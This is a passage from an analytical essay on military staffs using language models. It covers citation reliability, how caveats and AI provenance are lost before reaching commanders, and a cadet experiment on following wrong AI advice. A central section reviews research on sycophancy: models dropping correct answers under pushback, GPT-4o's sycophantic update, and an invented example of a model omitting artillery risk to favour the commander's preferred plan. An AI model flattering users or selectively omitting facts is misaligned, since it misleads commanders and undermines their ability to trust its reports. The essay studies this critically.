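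Staffs will meet both situations. A planner with a live link to the current doctrine paragraph is in roughly the same position as Kim and colleagues' participants. A commander who sees "*Road Movement*, para 4-13" in small type on a slide is closer to Ding and colleagues' participants, because he sees that a source exists but is unlikely to read it during the briefing.

### Military tools that search and cite

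The Pentagon presents retrieval as a protection against false answers. In its launch announcement for GenAI.mil, the CDAO claimed that RAG and grounding in Google Search make Gemini's outputs reliable and "dramatically" reduce the risk of hallucinations (made-up statements). Grounding means giving the model search results to base its answer on. Google Cloud (2025) promotes the product's search function as a way to boost productivity.

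BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some service members worry that using stored Google results by default could corrupt the data they work with. This is a reasonable concern for doctrine, since the open web holds current manuals alongside superseded ones and unofficial guides.

Asianet Newsable's *US War Dept launches ChatGPT Mil, Grok for Government on GenAI.mil* reports that ChatGPT Mil, the version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, lets users work with their own files, projects and custom assistants. A unit can therefore supply the current manuals itself, but someone has to replace them when new editions appear. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* points out that users can now get a first, second and third opinion from the platform's models. But three matching answers are weak evidence if all three models read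 the same outdated file.

The Army is building a more specialized tool, VICTOR. The U.S. Army's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026) promises soldiers "synthesized answers" drawn from doctrine and lessons learned, so they no longer have to search "a haystack of links". A first group of soldiers and civilians began testing it in August. According to MeriTalk's *Army Eyes Pre-Christmas Launch for ‘Victor’ AI Tool*, it draws on more than 1,500 Army databases and uses official information instead of the open internet.

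Restricting the tool to official sources should reduce the number of unreliable documents it finds, but official sources don't all carry the same authority. VICTOR's sources include journal articles, unit portals and operational data as well as doctrine. An article in an Army journal may give one major's opinion about convoy spacing, and a soldier could mistake that opinion for a rule if the answer blends it with text from the manual.

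Lieutenant General James Isenhower, who commands the Combined Arms Center, told reporters in September that he wanted to launch VICTOR before Christmas but would not rush it. His two conditions were that the system could reach enough databases with standardized data and that soldiers could easily use it on their own devices. A tool could meet both conditions and still cite the wrong paragraph.

Recent military benchmarks mostly score answers rather than citations. Park and colleagues' benchmark tests whether a model knows the answers to 2,638 open-ended and 973 multiple-choice questions on doctrine and defence news. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) scores answers to multiple-choice questions based on rules from doctrine. Its developers recorded the source of every question, so a citation test would be fairly easy to build. A tester could ask a tool to cite the rule behind each answer and compare its reference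 with the recorded one.

Such a test should score each kind of failure separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 97% of a tool's references exist, 90% of those support the claim, 95% of the supporting passages are current, and 90% of the current ones fit the case. The share of references that pass every check is

0.97 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.75

so a supplier could truthfully advertise that 97% of its references are real, while one in four gives the officer no sound basis for the answer.

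## Explanations fitted to what the commander seems to want

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe or want. A sycophantic model may change its answer, for example by withdrawing a correct march time after an officer objects to it. It may also mislead with true statements, such as by citing a manual accurately but choosing only the paragraphs that support the plan the commander already likes. An officer can catch the changed march time by checking it, but the selective citations will pass a fact check because each one is accurate.

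### How training comes to reward agreement

The human ratings used in training tend to favour agreement as well as confident wording. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers in which people had chosen the better one. They had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, then used those comparisons to predict people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, though they also favoured truthful answers. Each feature's effect was small, changing an answer's chance of being chosen by no more than about six percentage points.

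Training can turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Suppose a user states something false, and the reward model scores every answer that agrees g points higher than every answer that corrects him. In an idealised version of the training,

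new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β·g)

where β is how strongly the training favours high-scoring answers. If the model agreed 30% of the time before this training and g is 0.5, it agrees 54% of the time when β is 2 and 76% when β is 4. If g is negative, the same training makes it agree less often.

If a model almost never agreed with the false statement before training, its rate of agreement rises much less, from 1% to 7% when β is 4. Training should therefore increase sycophancy most on questions where the model's answers already varied. In staff work, these probably include many questions about what the enemy will do.

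Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement and that this shifted the language models' behaviour in every set-up they tried. Sharma and colleagues, however, found that selecting answers more strongly for high scores from the reward model behind Claude 2 increased some kinds of sycophancy and decreased others.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

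Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. A headquarters that chose between models by asking officers which they preferred could make the same mistake.

### Changing the answer

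Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants in use in 2023. They asked each one to comment on a text, then asked again about the same text with an added remark such as "I really like the argument". The comments became more positive when the user claimed to like the text and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. When the researchers replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Suggesting a wrong answer, even while adding "but I'm really not sure", lowered accuracy by up to 27%.

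Those models are long out of date, but later ones had the same problem. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, summarize two studies from 2025. Fanous and colleagues found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases involving medical and mathematical questions, and in 14.7% the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Wang and colleagues found that when users stated a wrong belief, models from seven families agreed 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%). United Nations University's *How Sycophancy Shapes the Reliability of Large Language Models* lists GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 among the models Fanous and colleagues tested, so these figures are also dated.

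The percentages are also hard to compare. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five ways researchers measure sycophancy. A model is sometimes right to change its answer, because an officer who objects to a march time may know that a road has closed. The 14.7% is therefore more informative to a staff than the 58.2%, since it counts only switches that made the answer worse.

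*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models approve of what users have done. The researchers gave 11 models, including GPT-5, 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The top comment on every post had blamed the poster, but on average the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases. The models were therefore more lenient than the forum, but showing that they sided with whoever was asking would also require the other person's version of each quarrel.

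### Choosing which facts to mention

A model that never states anything false can still strengthen a false belief. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations in which a user tries to decide between two possibilities. In each of 100 rounds, the user says which one seems more likely, and the chatbot looks at two facts and mentions one. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.

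An impartial chatbot picks one of the two facts at random, so it mentions misleading evidence 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot picks whichever fact better supports what the user just said. If the user leans the wrong way, it mentions misleading evidence unless both facts point to the truth, so it does this 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. With five facts to choose from, the figure would be 92%. A set of staff estimates contains dozens of facts, so a sycophantic model will usually find some that support a mediocre plan.

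The simulated users updated their beliefs perfectly by Bayes' theorem but assumed that the chatbot was impartial. Chandra and colleagues counted how often these users became at least 99% sure of the false possibility. They did so more often as the chatbot became more sycophantic, even when it could state only true facts. Warning the users made this less common but did not prevent it. Warned users were misled more by a chatbot restricted to true facts than by one that could invent them, probably because selective use of true facts is harder to detect. Real officers have other sources and can look at the whole estimate, so the simulation shows that the effect is possible but gives little indication of its size.

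Batista and Griffiths tested a similar idea on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. After each guess they rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and an AI system running GPT-5.1 gave them another example. They saw only two more examples before their final guess. Many people start with a narrower guess, such as "even numbers going up by two". An example like 8-10-12 seems to confirm that guess, although it fits the actual rule as well.

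| The AI's examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Came from a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Contradicted the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Fitted the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Were left to GPT-5.1's normal behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used unmodified GPT-5.1 were the least likely to find the rule, yet they became more confident. The gap between them and the random group is large (23.6 points, 95% interval 13 to 34), although more people in the random group quit before giving a final rating. The difference between examples that fitted the guess and examples that contradicted it could be due to chance.

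Sycophancy may not be the only reason for the unmodified model's result. The model might have offered 8-10-12 whatever the person had guessed, because that is an obvious way to continue 2-4-6, though the effect on the person would be the same.

The same could happen to an intelligence officer who suspects an attack in the north. She asks the model which reports support her view, and it cites one of trucks moving north on two nights and another of a new radio station transmitting there. Both reports are accurate, but they would also fit a routine resupply. She would learn more from a report that is likely if one explanation is true but not if the other is, such as a report of bridging equipment moving forward.

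### What agreement does to the user

Cheng and colleagues also ran two experiments on how agreement affects people. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable. People whose model took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologize or change. They also trusted the model's competence 8% more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

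Participants called the agreeing model "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disagreeing one, so they apparently did not notice the slant. In the other experiment, 804 people read invented conflicts, and the model's agreement raised their sense of being right by about two points. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and reached the same conclusions.

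The live experiment compared agreement with criticism and had no neutral model. The critical model may have caused some of the difference by making people doubt themselves, so agreement alone would probably add less than one point. A quarrel with a friend is also very different from a brigade plan. But a commander who has become surer of his plan and less willing to revisit it is in danger, because enemy action may force him to change it.

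Some evidence also suggests that an AI's agreement affects users' approval of it more than their confidence in their own opinions. In the experiments reported in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective AI 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. Their confidence in their opinions rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with no reliable difference between the versions. Discussing an opinion with an AI may therefore make people surer of it whether or not the AI is sycophantic. Developers would still have a reason to keep their models agreeable, since users rate an objective one lower.

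### How the commander's view gets into the prompt

After mission analysis, an American commander gives the staff planning guidance, which may name courses of action to develop or to drop. An officer who uploads this guidance, often for good reason, tells the model what the commander wants. *COA-GPT* (2024) describes a system designed to work this way, with doctrine and planning constraints in its first prompt. The paper tests how fast the system produces courses of action and how well they match strategic goals, but not whether it favours a plan just because someone prefers it.

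A leading question can reveal a preference without stating it. For example, "How does COA 1 get us to the town before the enemy's reserves?" assumes that COA 1 will get us there first. The preference may also appear earlier in the conversation or in a stored record of past conversations. OpenAI has seen cases in which this stored memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, but has no evidence that it generally does.

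The person writing the prompt is often a staff officer who already knows what the commander thinks. Subordinates have long told superiors what they want to hear, and Chandra and colleagues compare sycophantic chatbots to these "yes-men". A language model can make the habit harder to see. The officer guesses the commander's view and puts it in the prompt, and the model writes a case for it. The commander then sees both the officer and the AI system's output support his view, and may count them as two independent opinions when both are based on his own.

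Commanders can also ask a model directly, as business leaders do. TechTarget warns that a chatbot can take a chief executive's initial preference, smooth out its inconsistencies and return it as a polished recommendation. It cites a Deloitte survey in which 60% of executives said they regularly use AI to support decisions.

No published study seems to have tested sycophancy in a military planning scenario. Wilcox and Metcalf call the effect of generative AI on human decision-making in the US Army's trials "unexplored", and Defense One (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI tools affect their users. Academic Jobs reports that the Chinese military newspaper *PLA Daily* has warned about sycophantic AI in war, so Chinese officers may have similar worries.

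Researchers could easily run a basic test using 50 pairs of courses of action from old exercises. They would ask a model to compare each pair three times, once neutrally, once with a stated preference for the first, and once with a stated preference for the second, and count how often the recommendation followed the preference. They should also count how many of each plan's known weaknesses the model left out, because a model could keep its recommendation steady and still omit facts that count against the preferred plan.

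### One comparison, requested twice

Suppose a brigade has to take a town before enemy reserves arrive. COA 1 uses a northern road and COA 2 a southern one. An officer gives the model the staff estimates and writes, "Compare the two courses of action and recommend one." A colleague uploads the same estimates but writes, "The commander favours COA 1. Draft the comparison for the decision briefing." The model might use the estimates like this:

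| Fact in the estimates | Neutral request | Preference stated |
|---|---|---|
| COA 1 takes 9 hours, COA 2 takes 14 | Included | Included |
| Enemy reserves could arrive in 16 hours | Included | Included |
| COA 1 uses 25,000 litres less fuel | Included | Included |
| All of COA 1's supplies must cross one bridge | Included | Missing |
| Enemy artillery can reach that bridge | Included | Missing |
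| COA 2 has two supply roads, both out of artillery range | Included | Missing |
| **Recommendation** | **COA 2** | **COA 1** |

The neutral version recommends COA 2 because the brigade still arrives two hours ahead of the enemy and keeps its supply lines. The other version recommends COA 1 because the brigade arrives seven hours ahead and saves fuel. The example is invented, and a capable model may well mention the bridge both times.

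Every statement in the selective version is true, so the intelligence officer has to go back to the estimates to notice that it leaves out the bridge. If the model had instead written that enemy artillery could not reach the bridge, she would probably have objected at once. The tone would give her little warning, because a staff comparison is written in the neutral, expert style that Fan and colleagues found sustains trust better than flattery. If she had asked for the arguments on both sides, the model would probably have mentioned the bridge.

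A commander could reasonably choose COA 1 on these facts. He might accept the risk to the bridge because two hours is too thin a margin, and then send air defence and engineers to protect it. He will not send them if he doesn't know about the artillery.

Stating the commander's preference also makes the model's agreement weaker evidence that he is right. Suppose he is 60% sure that COA 1 is better. When asked neutrally, the model recommends COA 1 in 80% of cases where it is better and 20% of cases where it is worse. By Bayes' theorem, a neutral recommendation of COA 1 should make him 86% sure. When told his preference, the model recommends COA 1 in 95% of cases where it is better and 70% of cases where it is worse, so its agreement should make him only 67% sure. If he doesn't know how the officer worded the request, he may feel 86% sure anyway.

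### Serving intent without bending the facts

Staff officers may object that following the commander's guidance is their job. The commander decides what the operation is for and how much risk to accept, and a staff that ignored his wishes would waste time on plans he would never approve. On this view, a model that adapts to his guidance is doing what a good staff officer does.

The commander's guidance should change how much each consideration counts, but not the staff's assessment of the facts. Suppose the staff scores both plans out of five. COA 1 gets 5 for speed and 2 for security of supply, and COA 2 gets 3 and 5.

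| | COA 1 | COA 2 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and supply count equally | 5 + 2 = 7 | 3 + 5 = 8 | COA 2 |
| The commander says speed counts double | 10 + 2 = 12 | 6 + 5 = 11 | COA 1 |
| The model raises COA 1's supply score to 4 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 3 + 5 = 8 | COA 1 |

In the second row, the staff is serving the commander's intent. In the third, the model has distorted the assessment to suit his preference for COA 1, since the bridge is within artillery range whichever COA he prefers. The recommendation is the same in both rows, so he can tell them apart only if he sees the scores and weights.

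*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) makes a similar distinction for civilian users. It treats a model's response as legitimate support when it encourages an unsure user to think further, and as sycophancy when it accepts and builds on the user's assumption without examining it.

An officer who knows which plan the commander likes can also abuse the weights by trying different ones until that plan wins, and a model can do this for him in seconds. Agreeing on the weights before anyone scores the plans makes this harder. Putting the reason for a preference in the prompt also helps. The model can apply "Speed matters most, because the enemy's reserves are moving" to both plans as a criterion, whereas "the commander favours COA 1" gives it only a conclusion to support.

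A commander asks for a comparison to find out what he has missed, and a model cannot help with that by repeating his view. This is true even when the commander has good judgement and a model that follows it may be right more often than one that ignores it.

An officer can still reasonably ask for the best case for COA 1, for example to give a colleague something to argue against, as long as he labels the result as one-sided.

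## How a text's AI origin is lost on its way to the commander

An officer's label saying that a draft is one-sided helps only if it is still there when the commander reads the text. The label is part of the draft's provenance, the record of where the text came from, including whether a language model wrote it and what anyone checked. Staffs shorten and merge documents at every level, and they can easily cut provenance because it takes up space without changing the plan. The commander may then be unable to tell an analyst's conclusion from a model's unchecked suggestion.

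### From the prompt to the briefing

Suppose a captain in a brigade's intelligence section gives a model four reports and asks whether enemy tanks could cross the river at the northern ford before Friday. She confirms the water level with the engineers but has no time to find out about the far bank. Her paragraph then goes through four steps:

| Document | Wording | What the staff has dropped |
|---|---|---|
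| Model's answer | "Enemy tanks could probably cross at the northern ford before Friday if the water stays below 1.2 metres. None of the reports describes the far bank." | – |
| Section's estimate | "Enemy tanks could probably cross at the northern ford before Friday if the water stays below 1.2 metres." | The prompt, the model's name and the warning about the far bank |
| Merged staff product | "Enemy tanks could probably cross at the northern ford before Friday." | The captain's name, the water level and the fact that she checked it |
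| Chief of staff's edit | "Enemy tanks can cross at the northern ford before Friday." | "Probably" |
| Briefing slide | "Enemy crosses at northern ford by Friday" | The difference between what the enemy can do and what he will do |

Each edit is reasonable. The captain cuts the warning because it reads like a note to her, the planner has to fit six estimates into one document, and the chief of staff likes plain statements. People tend to leave reasoning off slides anyway.

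Staffs also trimmed caveats like this before they used language models. But a captain who had read the four reports and written the paragraph herself would probably have remembered that they didn't cover the far bank, and the commander could have found out by asking her. If a model summarized the reports for her, the caveat may remain only in her chat window.

Automation could leave even fewer people who remember. In July 2026, a Pentagon team in Hawaii built more than 20 custom agents for sailors and helped automate operational reporting and briefing preparation, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Under Fire After US Defence Department Caught Asking AI Chatbot*. An agent is a language model set up to carry out a task in several steps. If one agent writes a report and another turns it into slides, officers may never see the warning about the far bank.

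### How often a caveat survives

If a caveat has the same chance r of surviving each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of surviving n steps is rⁿ. With r = 0.7 and four steps, that is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

so about three caveats in four never reach the commander. The 0.7 is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure in a headquarters. At 0.9 per step, 66% would get through. To deliver 90% of caveats, each step would have to keep more than 97% of them.

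The formula underestimates how many caveats reach the commander if some are much more likely than others to survive each step. Suppose half of them survive each step 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time. The average survival rate at the first step is still 70%, but about 43% of all caveats reach the commander, nearly all of them from the first half. A caveat that changes the plan, such as "only if the bridge is standing", probably survives more often than one about how the staff got its answer.

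Losing a model's hedges may do less harm than losing the record of what people checked. In Sadi and colleagues' test, hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, but only about one answer in six had a hedge. If a staff removed three quarters of those hedges, the error rate among the unhedged statements reaching the commander would rise only from 40% to about 43%. A note such as "far bank not checked" is more useful to him than a hedge, because he can send a patrol to look at the bank.

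Losing a caveat can be disastrous whether or not a language model wrote the text. In late February 2026, a missile strike on an Iranian school killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two central failures: the military missed an intelligence analyst's note that the site was a school, and its systems did not communicate with each other.

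### The report on the Chinese ship

A real case closely resembles the captain's paragraph. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

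The Hindustan Times article *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* summarizes CNN's account of one case. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

The report was "formatted like any other", according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, and commanders treated it as accurate. Military aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that AI had produced its contents and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they stopped the operation.

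A human analyst could also have misread the manifest, but a commander who knew that a chatbot had identified the cargo could have asked to see the manifest before launching aircraft. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, so the model's name may also have been lost.

The evidence for all this is thin. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Hindustan Times article mentions no official statement from the Pentagon or the command involved. The story has since appeared in many outlets and in a letter from two members of Congress, but these accounts seem to go back to the same four people. Counting each article as separate confirmation would be a mistake familiar to intelligence analysts.

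### Two sections, one model

Analysts call it circular reporting when one report comes back through a second channel and is mistaken for a second source. A related error is to count many reports from one person as many sources. The presidential commission on the Iraq intelligence failure found that American defence intelligence had sent out almost 100 reports from Curveball, the defector who invented his story.

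Staff sections that use the same model can seem to confirm each other's conclusions independently. Suppose the intelligence section asks a model where the enemy will cross the river, and the engineers ask it which crossing suits tanks best. Both get the answer "the northern ford", and the briefer tells the commander that intelligence and the engineers agree.

Say the commander starts out thinking there is an even chance that the enemy will use the northern ford. Each section names that ford in 80% of cases where the enemy will use it and 20% of cases where he won't. Let c be the chance that the second section's answer merely repeats the first because both came from the same model. Then the odds that two matching answers are right are

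(0.8c + 0.64(1−c)) : (0.2c + 0.04(1−c))

| Chance that the second answer only repeats the first (c) | Chance that the enemy uses the ford when both sections name it |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 94% |
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 1 (complete repetition) | 80% |

If the second answer only repeats the first, the commander should be 80% sure instead of 94%. He can't make this correction unless he knows that both sections used a model and which model each used.

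When several staff sections use the same model, their shared source is harder to spot than in ordinary circular reporting, which an analyst can often trace through report numbers to a common original. The sections may have used different prompts and received differently worded answers, so there is no common document to find. Ordinary circular reporting can also happen if the engineers upload the intelligence section's estimate and the model repeats its conclusion.

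Agreement between sections still has some value if each section gave the model its own documents and checked the answer. Using different models may also help, now that GenAI.mil offers more than one. But suppliers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models may share some mistakes.

### Whether readers can recognise AI text

Most people are bad at telling whether a model wrote a text, so a commander who isn't told may not notice. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or a model had written short self-descriptions, such as dating profiles. Participants were right 50–52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human author, although models use these too.

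Experienced users can detect AI-generated text far more accurately. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five people who often used language models for writing to judge whether each of 300 articles was AI-generated. Their majority vote was wrong on only one article. As more officers use these tools every day, more of them may learn to spot unedited model prose.

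AI text is harder to recognise in staff products than in articles, because the standard order format leaves little room for personal style and several people may have edited the model's draft. Recognising it also becomes less useful as more staffs use models. If a model drafted nearly every paragraph in an estimate, the commander needs to know which ones somebody checked.

### Concealed use and the penalty for honesty

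Many people don't volunteer that they used AI. In Gillespie and colleagues' international survey, 57% of employees said they had hidden their AI use and presented AI-generated work as their own. In *GenAI.mil* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, cites an Anthropic study which found that many employees hide their use, some because they fear AI will replace them.

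Officers may have less reason to hide their use of AI, since the Pentagon's leaders want them to use it. In April 2026 Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, said the workforce was both encouraged and "pressurized" to use the new tools, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). That pressure could still give an officer a reason to hide how little he checked the AI's output.

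Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, report 13 experiments in which participants placed less trust in people who disclosed using AI than in people who didn't. A captain who labels her draft as AI-assisted may therefore be trusted less than a colleague who used the same model and didn't say so. If enough captains notice this, fewer of them will label their drafts, and readers will be wrong to assume that unlabelled text is human work.

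Labels can also make readers doubt accurate material. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and even when a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants seem to have assumed that the labelled headlines were produced entirely by AI.

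Suppose such a label, used in a headquarters, lowers acceptance of both right and wrong statements by ten points. If 90% of the statements are right, accuracy falls by eight points under the formula from the first section, because most of the additional statements readers reject are right. The label would still be worth having if accepting a wrong statement did more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

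Burke worries about a similar reaction to personnel reviews, and expects that some subordinates would prefer no feedback to AI-written feedback, even when it is correct. A soldier may reasonably feel that his commander owes him personal attention in a review. Officers may mind AI drafting less in an estimate, where items such as fuel tables carry no such obligation.

### What the rules require

Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires American intelligence agencies to cite the sources behind their analytic products and describe what affects those sources' quality. Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methodologies. Asking a chatbot to identify a ship's cargo is arguably a methodology. But both directives date from 2015, before these tools existed, and they apply to intelligence analysis, not to a brigade's supply estimate.

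The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces intelligence from maps and satellite images, has gone further. Its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that the agency now puts a template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around every such product. Breaking Defense reports that he suggested his was the first of the 18 US intelligence agencies to label products this way routinely. According to ExecutiveGov, he stressed that the president, the defence secretary and combat commanders need to understand the label.

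The label is clear but narrow. It covers only products that no human has edited, so the captain's paragraph would not qualify. The label is also easy to lose, because it is a border around the product. If an officer copies one sentence from a labelled product into an estimate, the border is not copied with it, and he has to add the label again.

The rules are looser for ordinary staff documents, and no public rule seems to require every US headquarters to mark AI-drafted text. In 2023 the Department of the Navy's chief information officer told users of generative AI to proofread and fact-check its output, but the commander won't know about the check unless someone records it. The summary of a Pentagon task force on generative AI (DoD, 2024) recommended simpler policies across the department and plain-language guidance on what these systems can and cannot do. Intelligence experts told CNN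 that different parts of the government use these tools under different orders and safety standards.

The Pentagon's general principles give such a rule only weak support. A 2021 memo set out six tenets of responsible AI, but it is "not a department instruction", according to Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes her review of ten AI projects. Officials on four of them said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets. The review covered weapons and analysis tools, so it is only indirect evidence about staff writing. The division that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten positions by February.

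Federal records rules might preserve evidence of AI use that the staff leaves out. *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) explains that the National Archives wants agencies to keep AI use and its results as a record if they rely on them to make decisions or conduct official business. Each agency decides when its use meets that standard, so one headquarters could keep the captain's chat as a record while another could discard it.

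In October, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia asked the White House how it keeps the inputs and outputs of AI chatbots, and cited the ship case as an example of misuse. Saved prompts would help investigators work out what went wrong, but would help a commander during a briefing only if someone on the staff looked them up.

The Canadian government's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence* asks federal institutions, including the Department of National Defence, to identify content they have produced with generative AI and to document their decisions. The guide is general guidance for public servants and doesn't explain how an officer should mark one AI-generated sentence in a merged order.

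### Reports to Congress

The Pentagon openly uses GenAI.mil to write reports for Congress, but has disclosed little about any particular report. Glassman gave the first known example in April 2026, though he did not identify the report. A team that had lost staff owed Congress a report, so he told its members to use the platform and "do the best you can". They came back about a week later and called the result the best report they had written in five years. The team probably used Gemini, since DefenseScoop described the other suppliers' models as not yet available.

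In June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he could load all the relevant papers and have the model draft an annual report in five hours, instead of using 200 hours of staff time. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites GAO figures showing that Congress required about 500 reports from the department in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020. Officials therefore have good reason to want faster drafting, and some of these reports may get little attention from anyone.

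Both accounts come from officials promoting the platform. Michael's numbers sound illustrative, and the team that called its report the best in five years was judging its own work. Neither man is quoted on how anyone checked the text, and neither DefenseScoop nor Rogelberg mentions a notice to Congress that a model had drafted it. The department did not respond to Rogelberg's request for comment. Such notices may exist, but a congressional reader can't tell from the public evidence which reports came from a model.

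Knowing how a report was drafted would help a committee's staff decide which figures to check. People who spent 200 hours on a report had usually read the papers behind it and could answer questions about them, whereas someone who spent five hours may have read only the draft. The department could answer that it stands behind every report it submits, and that Congress has never needed to know which staff member typed the first draft, but that only settles who is responsible for a mistake.

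On Michael's numbers, the department could spend 20 hours checking each draft and still save 175. It could also keep the prompt and the uploaded papers with the report. If a committee later questioned a figure, an official could find out whether it came from those papers or from the model.

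## Whether expertise protects officers

A commander who can't tell which sentences a model wrote depends on staff officers who know enough to spot its mistakes. The evidence on whether they can is mixed. In one experiment, West Point cadets followed wrong advice from an AI system less than half as often as civilians of about the same age. But physicians who had taken a course on AI still made more mistakes when a language model gave them wrong advice.

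An officer can have expertise in the task, expertise in AI, or rank and experience, and having one does not guarantee the others. A supply captain who knows how much fuel a truck burns on a mountain road has expertise in the task. If she also knows that a language model can invent a phase line, she has some expertise in AI. A colonel with 25 years of service outranks her but may not have worked out a fuel table since he was a lieutenant, and may never have used a language model.

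### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) comes closest to a direct test on officers. It compares 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy, who become Army officers when they graduate, with 702 civilians from nine countries. The cadets completed the survey task in May 2025, and the civilians had done the same task in 2022. All the civilians were 25 or younger and had attended university.

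Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by checking its wings and tail against a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave its own identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether this advice was right, and whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested.

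To measure mistakes, Kahn and colleagues used only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer:

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as an adjusted share of wrong-advice trials | 18.2% | 8.3% |

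The 9.0% and 3.9% understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the 1,592 and 516 trials seem to include some where the advice was right. The last row covers only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for differences between the groups in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and views of AI. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the other group, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

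The figures for rejecting right advice probably include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets did five easy rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so they should have received AI advice about 524 times. The 516 trials are nearly all of these, which suggests that few were excluded. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly, saw that the AI agreed and kept his answer would then count as having rejected right advice. The 44% and 45% are therefore poor evidence that either group distrusted good advice, or that the two groups distrusted it equally.

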